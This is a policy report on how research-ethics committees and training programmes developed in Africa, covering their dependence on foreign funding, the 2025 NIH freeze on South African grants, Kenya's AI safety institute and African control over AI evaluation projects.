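Review fees would not have solved this. Of the 50 proposals, 33 were local and 12 involved other institutions. If the committee had charged a hypothetical $500 for each of the 12, it would have earned $6,000, probably less than one administrator's salary. Fees can support a committee that reviews dozens of company trials, but most committees in smaller countries review fewer.

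The university did not require training, and one interviewee said the staff who had caused trouble over protecting participants were the ones who stayed away. None of the research staff interviewed fully understood informed consent. One of them thought he had been chosen to run a programme simply because he had done research for his master's degree. A committee can refuse a protocol, but someone with authority over staff has to require them to attend training.

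The assessment took place in the first year of the university's institutional partnership with Johns Hopkins, so it mostly describes what the university had already built. National law had contributed very little. Botswana had no national guidelines for research on people, and its only research statute, from the 1960s, covered anthropology. A health ministry committee also had to approve studies. Researchers complained about filling in two sets of forms, and some people worried that a ministry permit issued first might sway the university's committee.

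Outside demand explains the American registration better than it explains the caseload, two thirds of which was local. The university's ambitions seem to have mattered most here. It wanted to become "research intensive" by 2021, updated its strategic plan in 2008, set up a research office and required ethics approval for a wide range of studies. Hyder and colleagues add that Botswana is richer and more stable than many of its neighbours, and that its university could afford to hire highly trained staff from elsewhere in Africa. Poorer universities may not be able to do the same.

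### National laws in South Africa and Zambia

South Africa made ethics review a legal duty. Its National Health Act of 2003 created a National Health Research Ethics Council and required every institution that carries out health research to have its own registered committee or access to one. The council registers and audits the committees and hears complaints about them, and Essack and colleagues describe its guidelines as legally binding. A South African committee therefore has authority over studies without foreign funding, and it keeps that authority if an American grant ends.

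Training gave this system some of its leaders. *Research Ethics Committees in Africa* (Benatar, 2007) describes the first four years of the diploma at the University of Cape Town, which had trained 49 people. Of these, 16 were serving as chairs, deputy chairs or secretaries of ethics committees. Benatar was writing about his own programme, and some of the 16 may have held these posts before the course.

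A network of committee chairs grew out of the Cape Town course and its sister programme. If one committee refuses a study, the sponsor can take it to a more lenient one, and Benatar thought the network had reduced this. The chairs also agreed not to approve any study that lacked insurance for injuries caused by the research. If only one committee had adopted this rule, the main effect would have been to send sponsors to other committees. Because they all adopted it, sponsors who wanted South African participants had to buy the insurance. The committees had power because sponsors needed their approval, and the training helped them use it together.

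Zambia first wrote standards for health research into law in 2013, when it passed the National Health Research Act. Committees were already reviewing research there. Essack and colleagues give the number of committees in four southern African countries in 2017, and the populations below are rounded estimates for that year.

| Country | National rules | Committees | Population | People per committee |
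|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | Statutory council that registers committees | 30 | 57 million | 1.9 million |
| Botswana | No national guidelines as of 2010 | 4 | 2.3 million | 0.6 million |
| Zimbabwe | National guidelines | 3 | 14 million | 4.7 million |
| Zambia | National Health Research Act, 2013 | 3 | 17 million | 5.7 million |

Of the four countries, Botswana had the most committees for its population and, at least until 2010, the weakest national rules. Four countries are too few to support a firm conclusion, and a committee count does not measure how well the committees work. But the pattern is consistent with committees forming where there is research to review. South Africa is the region's main site for trials, and Botswana has hosted a great deal of American-funded HIV research for a country of its size. Laws seem to do more to define committees' duties and extend review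 to neglected research than to increase the number of committees.

### How programmes and national committees spread

Some trainees helped write their countries' research-ethics rules. Congolese scholars from a programme run by the University of North Carolina contributed to their country's first national guidelines. In India, Nandini Kumar used her Fogarty training to set up a national training programme at the Indian Council of Medical Research and helped draft the country's guidelines. Fogarty also credits its training at Makerere with giving graduates the expertise to set up Uganda's national system of ethics review, which has since overseen NIH-funded trials on HIV, tuberculosis and malaria. Uganda already had a committee that could approve an AIDS trial in the 1990s, so the trainees probably extended and organised review there more than they founded it.

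The West Africa Bioethics Training Program began in Nigeria and is now the Center for Bioethics and Research. The centre's *Our paper published*, a notice about an article its staff helped to write, calls the centre the model for later programmes in Ghana, Mali and The Gambia. The centre is not a neutral judge, but the claim is plausible, since a Ghanaian university can copy a Nigerian course more easily than one in Baltimore. However, the article covers programmes that Fogarty funded, so the spread of the model also followed one funder's grants.

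UNESCO worked with governments instead. Its member states agreed in the 2005 Universal Declaration on Bioethics and Human Rights that countries should set up independent ethics committees with members from several disciplines. UNESCO then began the Assisting Bioethics Committees programme, which advises governments on founding a national committee and trains its members over several years. The programme has helped roughly twenty countries, most of them in Africa, to set one up.

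Nobody appears to have published a count of how many of these committees still meet. The missing count matters because the method resembles UNESCO's science-policy missions of the 1960s and 1970s, which, by Davis's account, left many institutions that existed in name only. A national committee of this kind mainly advises ministers on questions such as cloning or organ donation. It may have no protocols to review, and no foreign funder or journal withholds funding or publication if it fails to meet.

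### Which cause mattered most

Training is the best-documented cause because its funders paid for the documentation. Its advocates have also been the most frank about its limits. In a reply to Benatar, also titled *Research Ethics Committees in Africa*, Kass, Hyder and colleagues (2007) wrote that starting and staffing committees "will never itself guarantee" more ethical research, though they thought it a critical first step. They had also found that training even a few people could change policy and practice at several institutions.

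Training is probably not the main reason that committees exist, because many committees, the American rule and the drug regulators' requirements were all in place before Fogarty made its first award. Outside demand probably did the most to create committees and to keep at least some of them busy.

Outside demand cannot be the whole explanation, though. Every country faced the same American rule, yet the University of Botswana's committee was nearly inactive for years after its founding. It became active when the university wanted it to, and then spent most of its time on local studies. Outside demand may be enough to get a committee registered, but a university or government has to give its members time and send it the research that foreigners have no interest in.

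The three causes also contributed to one another. Trainees drafted national guidelines, and funders who needed competent review paid for the training. Nobody seems to have tested the effect of training fairly, by comparing similar universities with and without trained staff that faced the same demand from sponsors. The available evidence suggests that training mainly affected what committees could do with their authority, as the South African chairs showed, while law mainly affected whether that authority would last. Whether the committees did their work well is a separate question.

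### Kenya's AI safety institute

Kenya has the closest equivalent in AI safety to a new national body that gained early foreign recognition. In March 2024 President William Ruto appointed Philip Thigo as special envoy on technology. In *What Kenya gets right on AI governance*, Opoku places the envoy's office within the Office of the President and the State Department for Foreign Affairs, and describes it as the country's diplomatic mission for emerging technologies. Eight months after the appointment, Kenya became a founding member of the international network of AI safety institutes, and Kenya News Agency quoted Thigo speaking at a plenary session of the network's first meeting.

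It is much less clear what Kenya's institute consists of. Reports on the network's joint tests credit the Kenyan contribution to "Kenya AISI". NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*, which uses the network's new name, describes all the members as government bodies. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists Kenya among "AI Safety Institutes and government mandated offices" without specifying which it is. In August 2025, the UCT AI Initiative, which counted no dedicated institute in any African country, proposed a single one for the whole continent.

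No founding law, staff list or budget for Kenya AISI appears to be public, most likely because the name refers to work that the envoy's office coordinates with a few specialists. The 152 billion shillings sometimes mentioned in connection with Kenyan AI is the cost of the whole five-year national strategy, according to The Standard's *Kenya bets Sh152 billion on AI to become Africa's technology hub*.

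Kenya is building other AI bodies, which may get a legal basis before its safety institute does. On 30 June 2026 the Cabinet created a committee of ministers to steer the strategy, according to *The Standing Cabinet Committee on Artificial Intelligence* by CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi. A draft policy proposes a steering committee, a council established by statute and a secretariat in the technology ministry, and an Artificial Intelligence Bill is pending. CIPIT's account of these bodies does not mention the safety institute. The International Science Council (2026) reports that Kenya relies mainly on its Data Protection Act of 2019 until a bill passes, and that most money for AI research in the country comes from foreign grants and multinational companies.

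Kenya AISI does have work to do, which came from abroad, as it did for many ethics committees. The network has published three joint tests, the latest from July 2025, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026). Singapore, Japan and Britain led the exercise on languages, and Kenya contributed the part on Kiswahili. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports that the models often mixed Kiswahili with English and misread some prompts, and that their answers were sometimes safe but inconsistent.

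The third exercise tested agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools. In the Kiswahili section of *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), two models acted as agents and two others judged them. The agents dealt with openly malicious users, well-meaning users who gave ambiguous or risky instructions, and users whose ordinary requests could cause harm if the agent was careless.

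*Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026), an outside assessment of this work, describes the Kiswahili material on agents as methodologically serious and reviewed by native speakers. Kiswahili was one of three languages, with Telugu and Hindi, in which the AI judges' verdicts differed most from those of human judges, so the native speakers were doing something the software could not. The test covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information, but not whether a model will produce harmful content in Kiswahili or whether users can trick it into doing so. A reader who knew only that a national institute had tested Kiswahili safety might well assume that the test had covered these risks too.

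The joint tests give Kenya AISI cases but no authority. An ethics committee decides whether a trial can begin, but no company has to wait for Kenya's result before releasing a model, and nobody pays a fee for that result. Kenya remains a network member in good standing. The UK AI Security Institute (2026) listed it when the network met in Seoul this year, and Capital FM's *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative* (2026) reports that it is working with Britain, Australia and others on a declaration about AI safety, with a particular interest in protecting children. Such diplomatic standing can help an office win a budget, but it can be lost when an envoy changes jobs.

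Two other African countries have started from domestic institutions. Rwanda approved a National Artificial Intelligence Agency in June 2026, which Whitehead (2026), in *Rwanda Approves National AI Agency*, calls the first dedicated AI institution in an African country. In October the Eswatini Standards Authority and a partner, AICE Africa, launched an AI Safety and Standards Centre of Excellence, according to allAfrica's *Eswatini, Aice Africa to Establish Ai Safety Centre* (2026). The laboratory for testing AI systems against local conditions is still a proposal. But the centre starts inside an existing public body that is used to setting standards and can charge for certification. Eswatini may therefore find it easier than Kenya to keep an office open, although Kenya has more experience of testing models.

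### Ethics committees begin to review AI

Ethics committees already have some legal power over AI, because testing an AI system on patients is research on people. If a hospital wants to test whether software that reads chest X-rays improves diagnosis, its committee can demand evidence that the software works on local patients before approving the study.

The Global Forum on Bioethics in Research, whose first meeting in 1999 had called for the Fogarty training, devoted its 2022 meeting in Cape Town to AI in global health. Shaw, Ali and colleagues report in *Research ethics and artificial intelligence for global health* that 87 people from 31 countries took part. They mainly discussed whether an AI system is the appropriate thing to build, whether a system developed in one place works in another, who is accountable for its decisions, and what individual consent means when a study uses AI. The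 participants made eight recommendations to people who govern AI, including impact assessments and fair partnerships.

Four leaders of Fogarty-funded training programmes discussed the same problems in Fogarty International Center's *The Ethical Use of AI Tools in Global Health Research* (2026). They thought that AI studies should meet the standards that committees already apply, such as scientific validity, a favourable balance of risk and benefit, and informed consent, but AI makes each standard harder to check. Rosamond Rhodes noted that people in rich countries have different medical histories, with more vaccines and antibiotics, so a model trained on their records may be wrong about patients elsewhere. Vina Vaswani asked how doctors can explain a system's reasoning to participants when they cannot trace it themselves. Rhodes also wanted committees to ask whether a model could harm many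 people at once, a risk that a single doctor's mistake seldom carries.

Some trainers have begun to prepare people for this. The University of Cape Town's new master's degree in global health ethics, which Fogarty funds until 2027, covers the ethics of AI and data science. Cheryl Macpherson, who runs a Fogarty programme, said former trainees now sit on committees that examine study design and the potential for harm.

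Committees may also start to use AI in their own work. Henry Silverman is preparing a study with colleagues in Cairo to show how efficiently AI can review protocols. This would clearly appeal to unpaid members with heavy teaching loads, like those in Botswana. Macpherson objected that a protocol may contain a sponsor's confidential plans, and that nobody can be sure what happens to them once they are in a commercial system. Silverman worried less about protocols, which contain no patient data, than about unpublished papers.

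An ethics committee has power over AI only in research. If a health ministry buys the X-ray software and installs it in fifty clinics, there is no study and so no protocol to review. A committee may therefore spend months on a trial with 200 patients while the same software reaches 200,000 others outside any study. Under the American rule, developers can also often train a model on old medical records without review, because research on records that cannot identify anyone does not count as research on people.

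## Dependence on outside money, expertise and equipment

A course or committee can have trained staff, a mandate and plenty of work and still close because its foreign funding ends. The research-ethics programmes faced this and other kinds of dependence, and found ways around some of them.

### A degree that its school could not afford

From 2004, with Fogarty funding, the University of North Carolina worked with the University of Namur in Belgium, the Kinshasa School of Public Health in the Democratic Republic of Congo and a medical centre in Madagascar to teach research ethics in French-speaking Africa. The Kinshasa school offered a master's degree in public health with a concentration in bioethics, which 19 students completed in two cohorts, in 2011 and 2014. In 2015 the school's leaders and the organisers decided to end the degree because the school would not have the money to run it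 after the NIH grant. Essack and colleagues give 2019 as the grant's last year, about four years after that decision.

They moved parts of the bioethics teaching into the school's other public health courses, which it was going to run anyway. This was probably the right decision, because the shortages went beyond money. Jobs in bioethics were rare in Congo and Madagascar, and trainees had to weigh their interest in the subject against the need to earn a living. With more money, the degree might have continued but its graduates might still not have found work. Many people who came to the workshops also knew little about the standards of scientific research, so the organisers had to spend time teaching those.

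Other results lasted longer. Scholars from the programme set up a bioethics unit at the school and won two research-ethics grants from the European partnership for clinical trials. Three earned doctorates, two of them in Kinshasa. The University of North Carolina hosts the website with the French teaching materials, so even these depend on the American partner. Essack and colleagues advise sponsors to fit their goals to the local institution's priorities and resources, and in some places to try single courses before starting a degree programme.

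### The freeze on South African grants

South Africa is far richer than Congo, but it had far more American money to lose. In February 2025 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to halt aid to the country, citing its land law and its genocide case against Israel. In March NIH began to freeze or terminate its nearly 280 grants for projects there, according to Science's *NIH restores grants to South Africa scientists* (2025). On 1 May NIH announced that American grant-holders could no longer pass part of their money to partners abroad. It had funded about 3,600 of these "subawards" worldwide in 2024, worth more than $400 million.

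The freeze was partial. In late June 2025 NIH told its staff that about 100 grants that South African researchers held directly could proceed, and that clinical studies with subawards could continue under a temporary arrangement. The ban on new awards remained until a memo of 17 August 2026, nearly 18 months after Trump's order, according to GroundUp's *World’s largest research funder lifts ban on South Africa* (2026). *NIH Lifts Ban On Research In South Africa* (Cullinan, 2026) quotes NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, who wrote that NIH grants were meant to "foster global scientific exchange" and so were not foreign aid. Whether a grant was frozen had therefore depended on how officials interpreted the order.

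By then the Desmond Tutu HIV Centre in Cape Town had laid off staff, and its director, Linda-Gail Bekker, told GroundUp that the American trial networks had long since stopped sending it new protocols. In August 2025 the South African Medical Research Council announced about R600 million in rescue money. The country's Treasury gave about two thirds, and the Gates Foundation and the Wellcome Trust gave most of the rest. Bekker said her centre's share was far less than it had lost. South Africa could replace only part of the American money, and the Kinshasa school had no comparable treasury to turn to.

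Nobody appears to have published an account of how the ethics committees fared. South African law requires them, so their legal position was secure, but fewer new protocols meant less work and, where they charge sponsors for review, less income. Fogarty's ethics grants to the universities of KwaZulu-Natal and Cape Town probably resumed in June 2025, because the universities held them directly. Zimbabwe's new master's programme in research ethics, which George Washington University runs with the University of Zimbabwe, looked more at risk, because the temporary arrangement for subawards covered studies on people, not degree courses.

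Trials already under way raised an ethical problem that committees could not solve, because a committee can suspend a trial but cannot make a sponsor keep paying for it. In allAfrica's *South Africa* (2025), Wasserman, a researcher whose team ran a tuberculosis trial, explained that its participants would have to take treatment for longer than if they had never joined. They had not consented to that. South African committees might in future ask sponsors for a funded plan for closing a study early, much as their chairs once jointly insisted on insurance for injuries. A government agency might refuse this condition, and committees would then have to decide whether to turn the study away.

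The August memo also ended Fogarty training grants for South Africans. BusinessTech's *United States hands another win to South Africa* (2026) reports that from 5 December 2026 Fogarty will not consider applications from South Africa or pay to train its scientists. AVAC (2026), an HIV-prevention advocacy group, says this is because South Africa is an upper-middle-income country and a member of the G20 group of large economies. An older NIH call on OpenGrants shows that Fogarty had long excluded such countries but made an exception for sub-Saharan Africa. Only South Africa benefited from the exception, since no other country in the region belongs to the G20.

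South Africa can arguably pay to train its own ethicists, since its treasury can provide R400 million for research. But its universities also train people from other African countries, as the KwaZulu-Natal master's programme has done. That programme's current grant ends in 2026 and Cape Town's in 2027, and neither university can now apply from South Africa for another. Zimbabwe's is the only Fogarty programme on Essack and colleagues' list for the region that has funding beyond 2027.

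The two Trump administrations also proposed abolishing Fogarty itself, the first in 2017 and the second in its budget request for 2026, but Congress kept the center both times. Fogarty International Center's *March 26-27, 2026 Advisory Board Meeting Summary Minutes* (2026) put the center's budget for the year at $95.162 million, the same as the year before. A level budget buys less each year as prices rise, and the center typically relies on partners to double its budget. An African university planning a two-year degree has no influence over these decisions.

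### Whose health the research must serve

The remaining money is restricted to certain purposes. In 2025 NIH adopted a rule that research abroad must have a clear scientific reason for not taking place in the United States and a direct potential to produce knowledge relevant to Americans' health, according to Fogarty International Center's *September 4-5, 2025 Advisory Board Meeting Summary Minutes* (2025). The August 2026 memo applied both requirements to South African projects and added a State Department review.

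Most HIV and tuberculosis research should pass, because Americans also catch these diseases. Studies of sleeping sickness, or of how to deliver a cheap treatment in a clinic without a laboratory, will be less likely to pass. The Bangkok AZT trial would have been a difficult case, because it tested a cheaper substitute for a treatment that American women already had. Its sponsors could have argued that a short course would help American women who first saw a doctor late in pregnancy, but Thailand's health ministry needed the result for a different reason.

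The Declaration of Helsinki, an international code of research ethics, asks that research on vulnerable groups respond to their health needs. A committee in Kampala may therefore have to judge whether a study that NIH chose for its value to Americans is also worth doing for Ugandans. Many studies will meet both standards. But the committee never sees studies that would be valuable only to Ugandans, because nobody funds them, so even a strict and independent committee cannot correct this kind of dependence.

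Fogarty has adapted its case for ethics training to the new priorities. At a 2025 board meeting, its acting director, Peter Kilmarx, presented material on how its programmes, including bioethics, benefit Americans' health (Fogarty International Center (2025)). In his column in Fogarty International Center's *Global Health Matters* (2025), he argued for "an America-first global health strategy". Fogarty's older argument, that NIH's own studies abroad need competent ethics review, still applied. Uganda alone hosted hundreds of these studies, according to NIH's *Fogarty African Bioethics Post-Doctoral Training Program* (2024), the summary of a grant to Johns Hopkins, Makerere and Oxford.

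This shared interest may have protected ethics training when other programmes closed. In September 2025 Fogarty's staff presented its board with plans to continue the bioethics programme, with five-year awards for degree training. The case for the programme would weaken if NIH did less research in Africa, although African committees would still have local studies to review.

People in the region sometimes choose the problems that an externally funded programme covers. The staff of the South African Research Ethics Training Initiative (SARETI), which runs the KwaZulu-Natal master's degree, invited former students to a symposium and used the priorities they named to design a doctoral programme. Fogarty, which chose the field and the type of grant, then funded it. SARETI's staff also gave the latest version of the master's degree a legal emphasis, to strengthen the legal expertise on African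 ethics committees.

### Programmes and tools that lasted

SARETI has survived longer than almost any other African programme of its kind. The same core team ran its first three rounds and now runs the doctoral programme, 24 years in all. Essack and colleagues think this continuity has earned trust and improved the training. The grants lapsed between the end of the second round in 2010 and the start of the third in 2012, and again for at least a year before the fourth began in 2021. A team that depended on the grants for its salaries would probably have broken up.

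The programme also depended on particular people. It began at the University of Pretoria and moved to KwaZulu-Natal largely because its leadership passed from Carel IJsselmuiden to Douglas Wassenaar. Two colleagues, Ann Strode and Zaynab Essack, took over the master's degree in 2021 under a succession plan, and two graduates of the current round already teach on the degree. These steps made SARETI much less likely to end when its founders retire.

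But SARETI never found an income of its own. Eight students enrolled in 2024. For 2025 the organisers offered five scholarships, and three people accepted. Tuition fees from classes this small could not cover the cost of staff, and many of the students could not attend without a scholarship. Though the team has lasted, it still depends on grants that it must win in a new competition every five years, and from this month its main funder no longer accepts its applications.

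Fogarty funded a diploma at Stellenbosch University from 2011 to 2016. The diploma produced 40 graduates from ten countries and 16 published papers. From this experience, its organisers suggested that funders should link training money to new academic posts in the trainees' home institutions. A post in a university budget can outlast a grant, and such posts would also have helped the Kinshasa graduates who could not find work in ethics.

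Local organisations can also take over equipment. Ethics committees handle large numbers of protocols, amendments and letters, and many have done this on paper. The Council on Health Research for Development, a Geneva organisation that IJsselmuiden led, developed software called RHInnO Ethics to move this work online, make procedures more consistent across committees and check quality as reviews proceed. EthiXPERT, an African non-profit led by a SARETI graduate, now owns and manages the software. It can decide which features African committees need without asking a foreign developer for changes. It still has to find money for maintenance, and Essack and colleagues do not say where this comes from.

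Many committees cover some of their costs with review fees, which foreign sponsors pay because they need the committees' approval. Fees are safer than a single grant because they come from many sponsors and continue for as long as the trials do. But sponsors can all withdraw at once. A committee that earned half its fees from American-funded trials would have lost much of that income during the South African freeze, while also having to deal with the interrupted trials. A university protects its committee better by paying the secretary's salary from its ordinary budget, if it can afford to.

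The programmes and committees that survived all belonged to institutions with their own reasons to keep them, or to people employed by such institutions. SARETI's staff were university academics, the Kinshasa teaching moved into courses that the school already ran, and South African law requires institutions to have a committee. They were also fairly cheap to run, and local people controlled them before the outside money stopped. But most of this evidence comes from people who ran the programmes, and a committee that stopped meeting is unlikely to be written about, so others with the same advantages may have failed unnoticed.

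### Twelve African AI evaluation projects

Some African work close to AI is already at risk because a grant is ending. Fogarty helps lead an NIH programme on health data science in Africa, with 38 awards and partners in 22 African countries. In 2026 the NIH fund that supports it announced that it would not pay for a second stage, and a Fogarty official thought it unlikely that any one foundation would take over (Fogarty International Center).

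People who test AI systems also depend on equipment more than ethics committees do, because they need computers and access to the model. Sumaya Nur Adan and colleagues examined this dependence in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), asking whether Africans who take part in testing AI can also decide what to test, run the tests, publish the results and repeat the work later.

They separated two kinds of control, and a team can have one without the other. Design authority is control over which harms count, which tasks the model gets, how to score the answers and who writes up the findings. It has two levels, since a team may write some of the tasks while someone else sets the scoring rules. Infrastructure authority is control over computing power, data, funding and access to the model, including the terms on which others can take these away.

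The researchers searched for projects from November 2022 to December 2025 that evaluated AI for African languages, institutions or users. They examined 47 of more than 200 sources closely and kept 12 projects. Three researchers classified each project separately and settled disagreements by discussion, which produced three groups of projects.

In "extractive collaboration", outsiders control the infrastructure and all or most of the design. For example, hospitals in Egypt, Uganda, Ghana, Malawi and Algeria supplied fetal ultrasound scans for a study by a team in Barcelona. The paper credits ten authors from African institutions with collecting images, but the Spanish team built the model and did all the analysis. The African hospitals lacked the specialists and the authority to run the study. Expensive hardware was not the obstacle, since the Spanish team used a single ordinary graphics card.

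In "dependent innovation", Africans design the evaluation but cannot run or continue it without outside resources. Masakhane, a network of African language researchers, led several of these projects. For the Uhura test, its members translated questions on science and truthfulness into six African languages and put them to models from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI supplied free credits to use its models, and several co-authors worked for the company. IrokoBench, also led by Masakhane, covered 17 languages and relied on five short-term sources of support. The researchers also put two desk studies in this group, a Kenyan critique of an OpenAI medical test and a review from Rwanda of AI in African universities. Neither team had to run a model, but both would need outside resources to carry out their proposals.

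In "constrained independence", Africans control the design and at least part of the infrastructure but have too little money to expand or continue. Sunbird AI in Uganda tested how much recorded speech a system needs to learn to transcribe Kinyarwanda and Kikuyu. A Hewlett Foundation grant paid for the test's use of high-end processors, which took about 20 hours. A South African team with no special funding collected and labelled more than 115,000 tweets in five languages for a project called SAfriSenti, using university computers, some paid cloud services and volunteers. Lelapa AI, a South African company, built and tested its own small language model, InkubaLM, on eight processors that Microsoft provided free and could withdraw.

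| Group | Who controls the design | Who controls the infrastructure | Projects | Independence of the African participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive collaboration | Outsiders, wholly or mostly | Outsiders | Kenya's part in two joint tests; the Barcelona ultrasound study; an American study of medical models and herbal remedies | None or minimal for Kenya; not rated for the others |
| Dependent innovation | Africans | Outsiders, or none used | Uhura, IrokoBench, AfroBench; the Kenyan critique and the Rwandan review | Partial for the three tests; limited to the analysis for the two desk studies |
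| Constrained independence | Africans | Africans, wholly or partly | Sunbird, SAfriSenti, InkubaLM | High for Sunbird and SAfriSenti; partial for InkubaLM |

No team that controlled only the design of its evaluation had more than partial independence. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that this result follows partly from their definitions, which count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. The more informative finding is that three of the eight evaluations they could rate had African designers but outside infrastructure, and only two had full African control of both design and infrastructure.

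The researchers count a charity's grant as the evaluators' own resource, because the funder cannot usually withdraw it at will, but they count a company's free credits as giving only partial control. The NIH did freeze grants part-way through, which suggests this rule is too generous. Even with a reliable funder, Sunbird's independence lasts only as long as its grant, as the researchers note. Still, the distinction is reasonable, since a charity seldom cares whether a speech system gets a bad score, while an AI company has a direct interest in the results of tests on its own models.

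None of the companies whose credits the projects used offers long-term, automatically renewing access, and none discloses its rules on what researchers may publish. None of the 12 projects had documented access to a company's model before release. African evaluators could therefore report problems only after the company had decided to sell the product, and they had no guarantee that they could test the next version.

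The sample has only 12 cases, and two of them cover the same Kenyan institute in different exercises. It includes only projects that left enough public documents to study. The researchers did not use interviews as evidence, so they may have missed private agreements about access.

### Kenya and Canada in the joint tests

Adan and colleagues then checked whether the pattern was unique to Africa. They recorded what each of the ten members of the international network of AI safety institutes did in the network's three published joint tests. Most members are rich, so if poverty alone explained the division of labour, those members should all have run models themselves.

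The United States, Britain and Singapore led the first test, in November 2024, and the report names no other institute's role. The results covered Swahili and Yoruba, but there is no documented African role in analysing them.

Kenya had a named role in the second test, in February 2025, in which its staff judged the models' answers in Kiswahili and wrote the analysis for that language. Singapore wrote the guide for judging answers, built the scoring tools and ran the models in all ten languages on its own platform. Both models were open-weight, so others could download them and run them on their own machines. To repeat the test, Kenya would have needed suitable computers, but not continued access through a company.

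By the third test, in July 2025, Kenya was helping with the design. Its staff wrote ten new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, along with the software tools the tasks required. France's was the only other institute outside the leaders to contribute new tasks. The Kenyan staff also translated material, judged answers and helped to analyse the cybersecurity results, and they are co-authors of the research paper. But Singapore ran the Kenyan tasks, using its own scoring instructions. France, South Korea and Australia also contributed substantially to the design, and all three ran models themselves. Kenya gained influence over what the test covered, but there is no record that it gained the means to run one.

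Canada's position resembled Kenya's. Its staff translated material, judged answers, wrote the analyses for Cantonese and Farsi and helped with the cybersecurity work, but no report records them running a model in any of the three exercises. Canada had a smaller part in design than Kenya, since it contributed no new tasks. Japan ran its own tests in the second exercise, but there is no record of it running any in the third. In that exercise, the EU's AI Office ran cybersecurity tests that others had designed, the reverse of Kenya's role. National income therefore does not explain who ran the models, and some of the division of labour probably reflects convenience.

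However, the resemblance may be superficial. Canada could probably pay for the computers and run the same tests next month if it chose. If Kenya could not, then only Canada has chosen this role. The public reports are not enough to settle this, as Adan and colleagues say, and they may also describe the leaders' work more fully than anyone else's. Interviewing each institute would help more than rereading the documents.

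Adan and colleagues say Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but they found no public record of it having its own computers. The team and mandate are hard to confirm because little about the institute is public. If it does have both, its clearest gaps are computing power and access to models, which a partner could supply without another round of training.

They propose changing the terms of joint testing as well as its budget. They want each institute to have direct access to the models, to lead at least one part of the exercise, including its scoring, and to have written terms lasting several years. Members should also be free to publish separately and to keep using the data and tools they helped to build. The leaders would give up very little by allowing this continued use, and Kenya could then run its ten fraud tasks on each new model that reached the country,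 using either rented computers or the companies' ordinary paid services. The published reports do not mention a right to continued use.

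## Whether the norms fit local priorities

An ethics committee with trained staff, a legal mandate and its own income can still spend its time on problems that matter more abroad than at home. Critics have raised this concern about research-ethics training since its early years, and some now raise it about AI safety.

### The charge against research-ethics training

De Vries (2015), in *Good Without God*, compares Western bioethicists with Christian missionaries. When host countries resisted Western missionaries, mission organisations began to bring local people to the West, train them and send them home to spread the message in local terms. De Vries thinks the Fogarty programme, a European master's degree and the Wellcome Trust's courses followed the same plan, with the Belmont Report and the Declaration of Helsinki as their gospel. He accepts that the sponsors meant well, but argues that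 ideas travelled only one way. For example, the organisers of the Ibadan workshop hoped that training would help scientists from developing countries contribute to international debates, but they measured how well Nigerians had learned Western principles and regulations, and did not look for anything to learn from Nigerian traditions.

Most of these courses teach four principles: respect for autonomy (a person's right to make their own decisions), doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. Autonomy causes the most trouble. De Vries and Leslie Rott interviewed 21 students at the European master's programme, most of them from places where Christianity is not the main religion. A Muslim student said Islam puts justice above autonomy and the neighbourhood before oneself. Another, who had been reading a Buddhist account of ethics based on compassion, thought "compassionate paternalism" was "not that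 bad".

Students also found that the cases did not match the problems they would face at home. The programme had whole courses on assisted reproduction and on human genetics. When students from India and elsewhere asked to discuss HIV, the teachers told them it was a European course. The interviews cover a small group at one programme, which taught general bioethics, whereas Fogarty taught mainly research ethics. Still, about a quarter of the Fogarty trainees surveyed in 2013 also wanted more attention to Africa.

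Another complaint is that the training served foreign-sponsored trials more than everyday care. An Indian student told the interviewers that her medical school had taught how doctors should treat patients, and that American-style bioethics arrived later, with international research. A student from Eastern Europe said that a genetics centre in her country had set up review boards because a French partner asked for one. *Erasmus Mundus Master of Bioethics*, a defence of the European programme, summarises a harsher criticism by Chattopadhyay and De Vries, who call bioethics a tool of moral imperialism. It also reports that De Vries and Rott suspect international courses began just as companies were moving trials to poorer countries.

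The timing does match, but Fogarty was open about the connection, arguing that NIH's studies abroad needed competent review. The stronger point is that the money left out the ethics of ordinary medical care. A research ethics committee has no say over a clinic where nurses demand bribes or doctors do not explain a diagnosis, and far more people visit clinics than join trials.

In *Decolonizing Bioethics in Africa*, the Nigerian philosophers Fayemi and Macaulay-Adeyelure (2016) accept part of the charge. They call the spread of bioethics on the continent "an unintended imperialistic project" but attribute it largely to African institutions that adopt Western models with little change. Kenya's rules on labelling genetically modified food, for example, rest on the idea of informed individual choice. They think it would be wrong to blame Western sponsors for what African regulators copy. They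 also point out that Western agencies pay for many of the continent's bioethics networks, and expect this to continue while African governments contribute little.

Other African scholars respond to Western dominance by calling for an "African bioethics" that draws on indigenous philosophy. Fayemi and Macaulay-Adeyelure reject this because they put people's pressing needs ahead of cultural authenticity. By their standard, a course on HIV trials taught from an American textbook may serve Uganda better than a course on African personhood that ignores HIV.

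### Who decides whether a woman joins a trial

Imported rules and local custom conflict most often over individual consent. Suppose researchers want to enrol a married woman of 24 in a malaria vaccine trial in a village where the chief speaks for the community and husbands usually decide about medical care.

Under the Belmont principles, researchers explain the study to a woman and she decides whether to take part, but by local custom the chief and her husband decide. One of the students De Vries interviewed described something similar in rural India, where families sign patients' hospital admission and discharge forms. *Translating and Adapting Research Bioethical Principles to the African Socio-Cultural Contexts* (2026), a review, links such customs to communal values and relational personhood, the view that people are who they are through their relationships. A woman who holds this view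 may think it improper to sign alone. If she signs because an educated stranger has asked her to, her signature is poor evidence that she chose freely.

Many research teams combine the two procedures. They ask the chief for permission to work in the village, hold a meeting for families, and then speak to the woman in private. If the chief refuses, the team leaves. If he agrees but she declines, the team does not enrol her and must keep her refusal confidential so that nobody can punish her for it.

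This procedure fails when a woman wants to join a study and her husband forbids it. The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences guidelines require only the woman's consent. But if she enrols against his wishes, she may face violence at home, where the researchers can't protect her. If the team turns her away, it lets her husband decide. Neither course satisfies both sets of values, so a committee has to decide which outcome is worse in that village.

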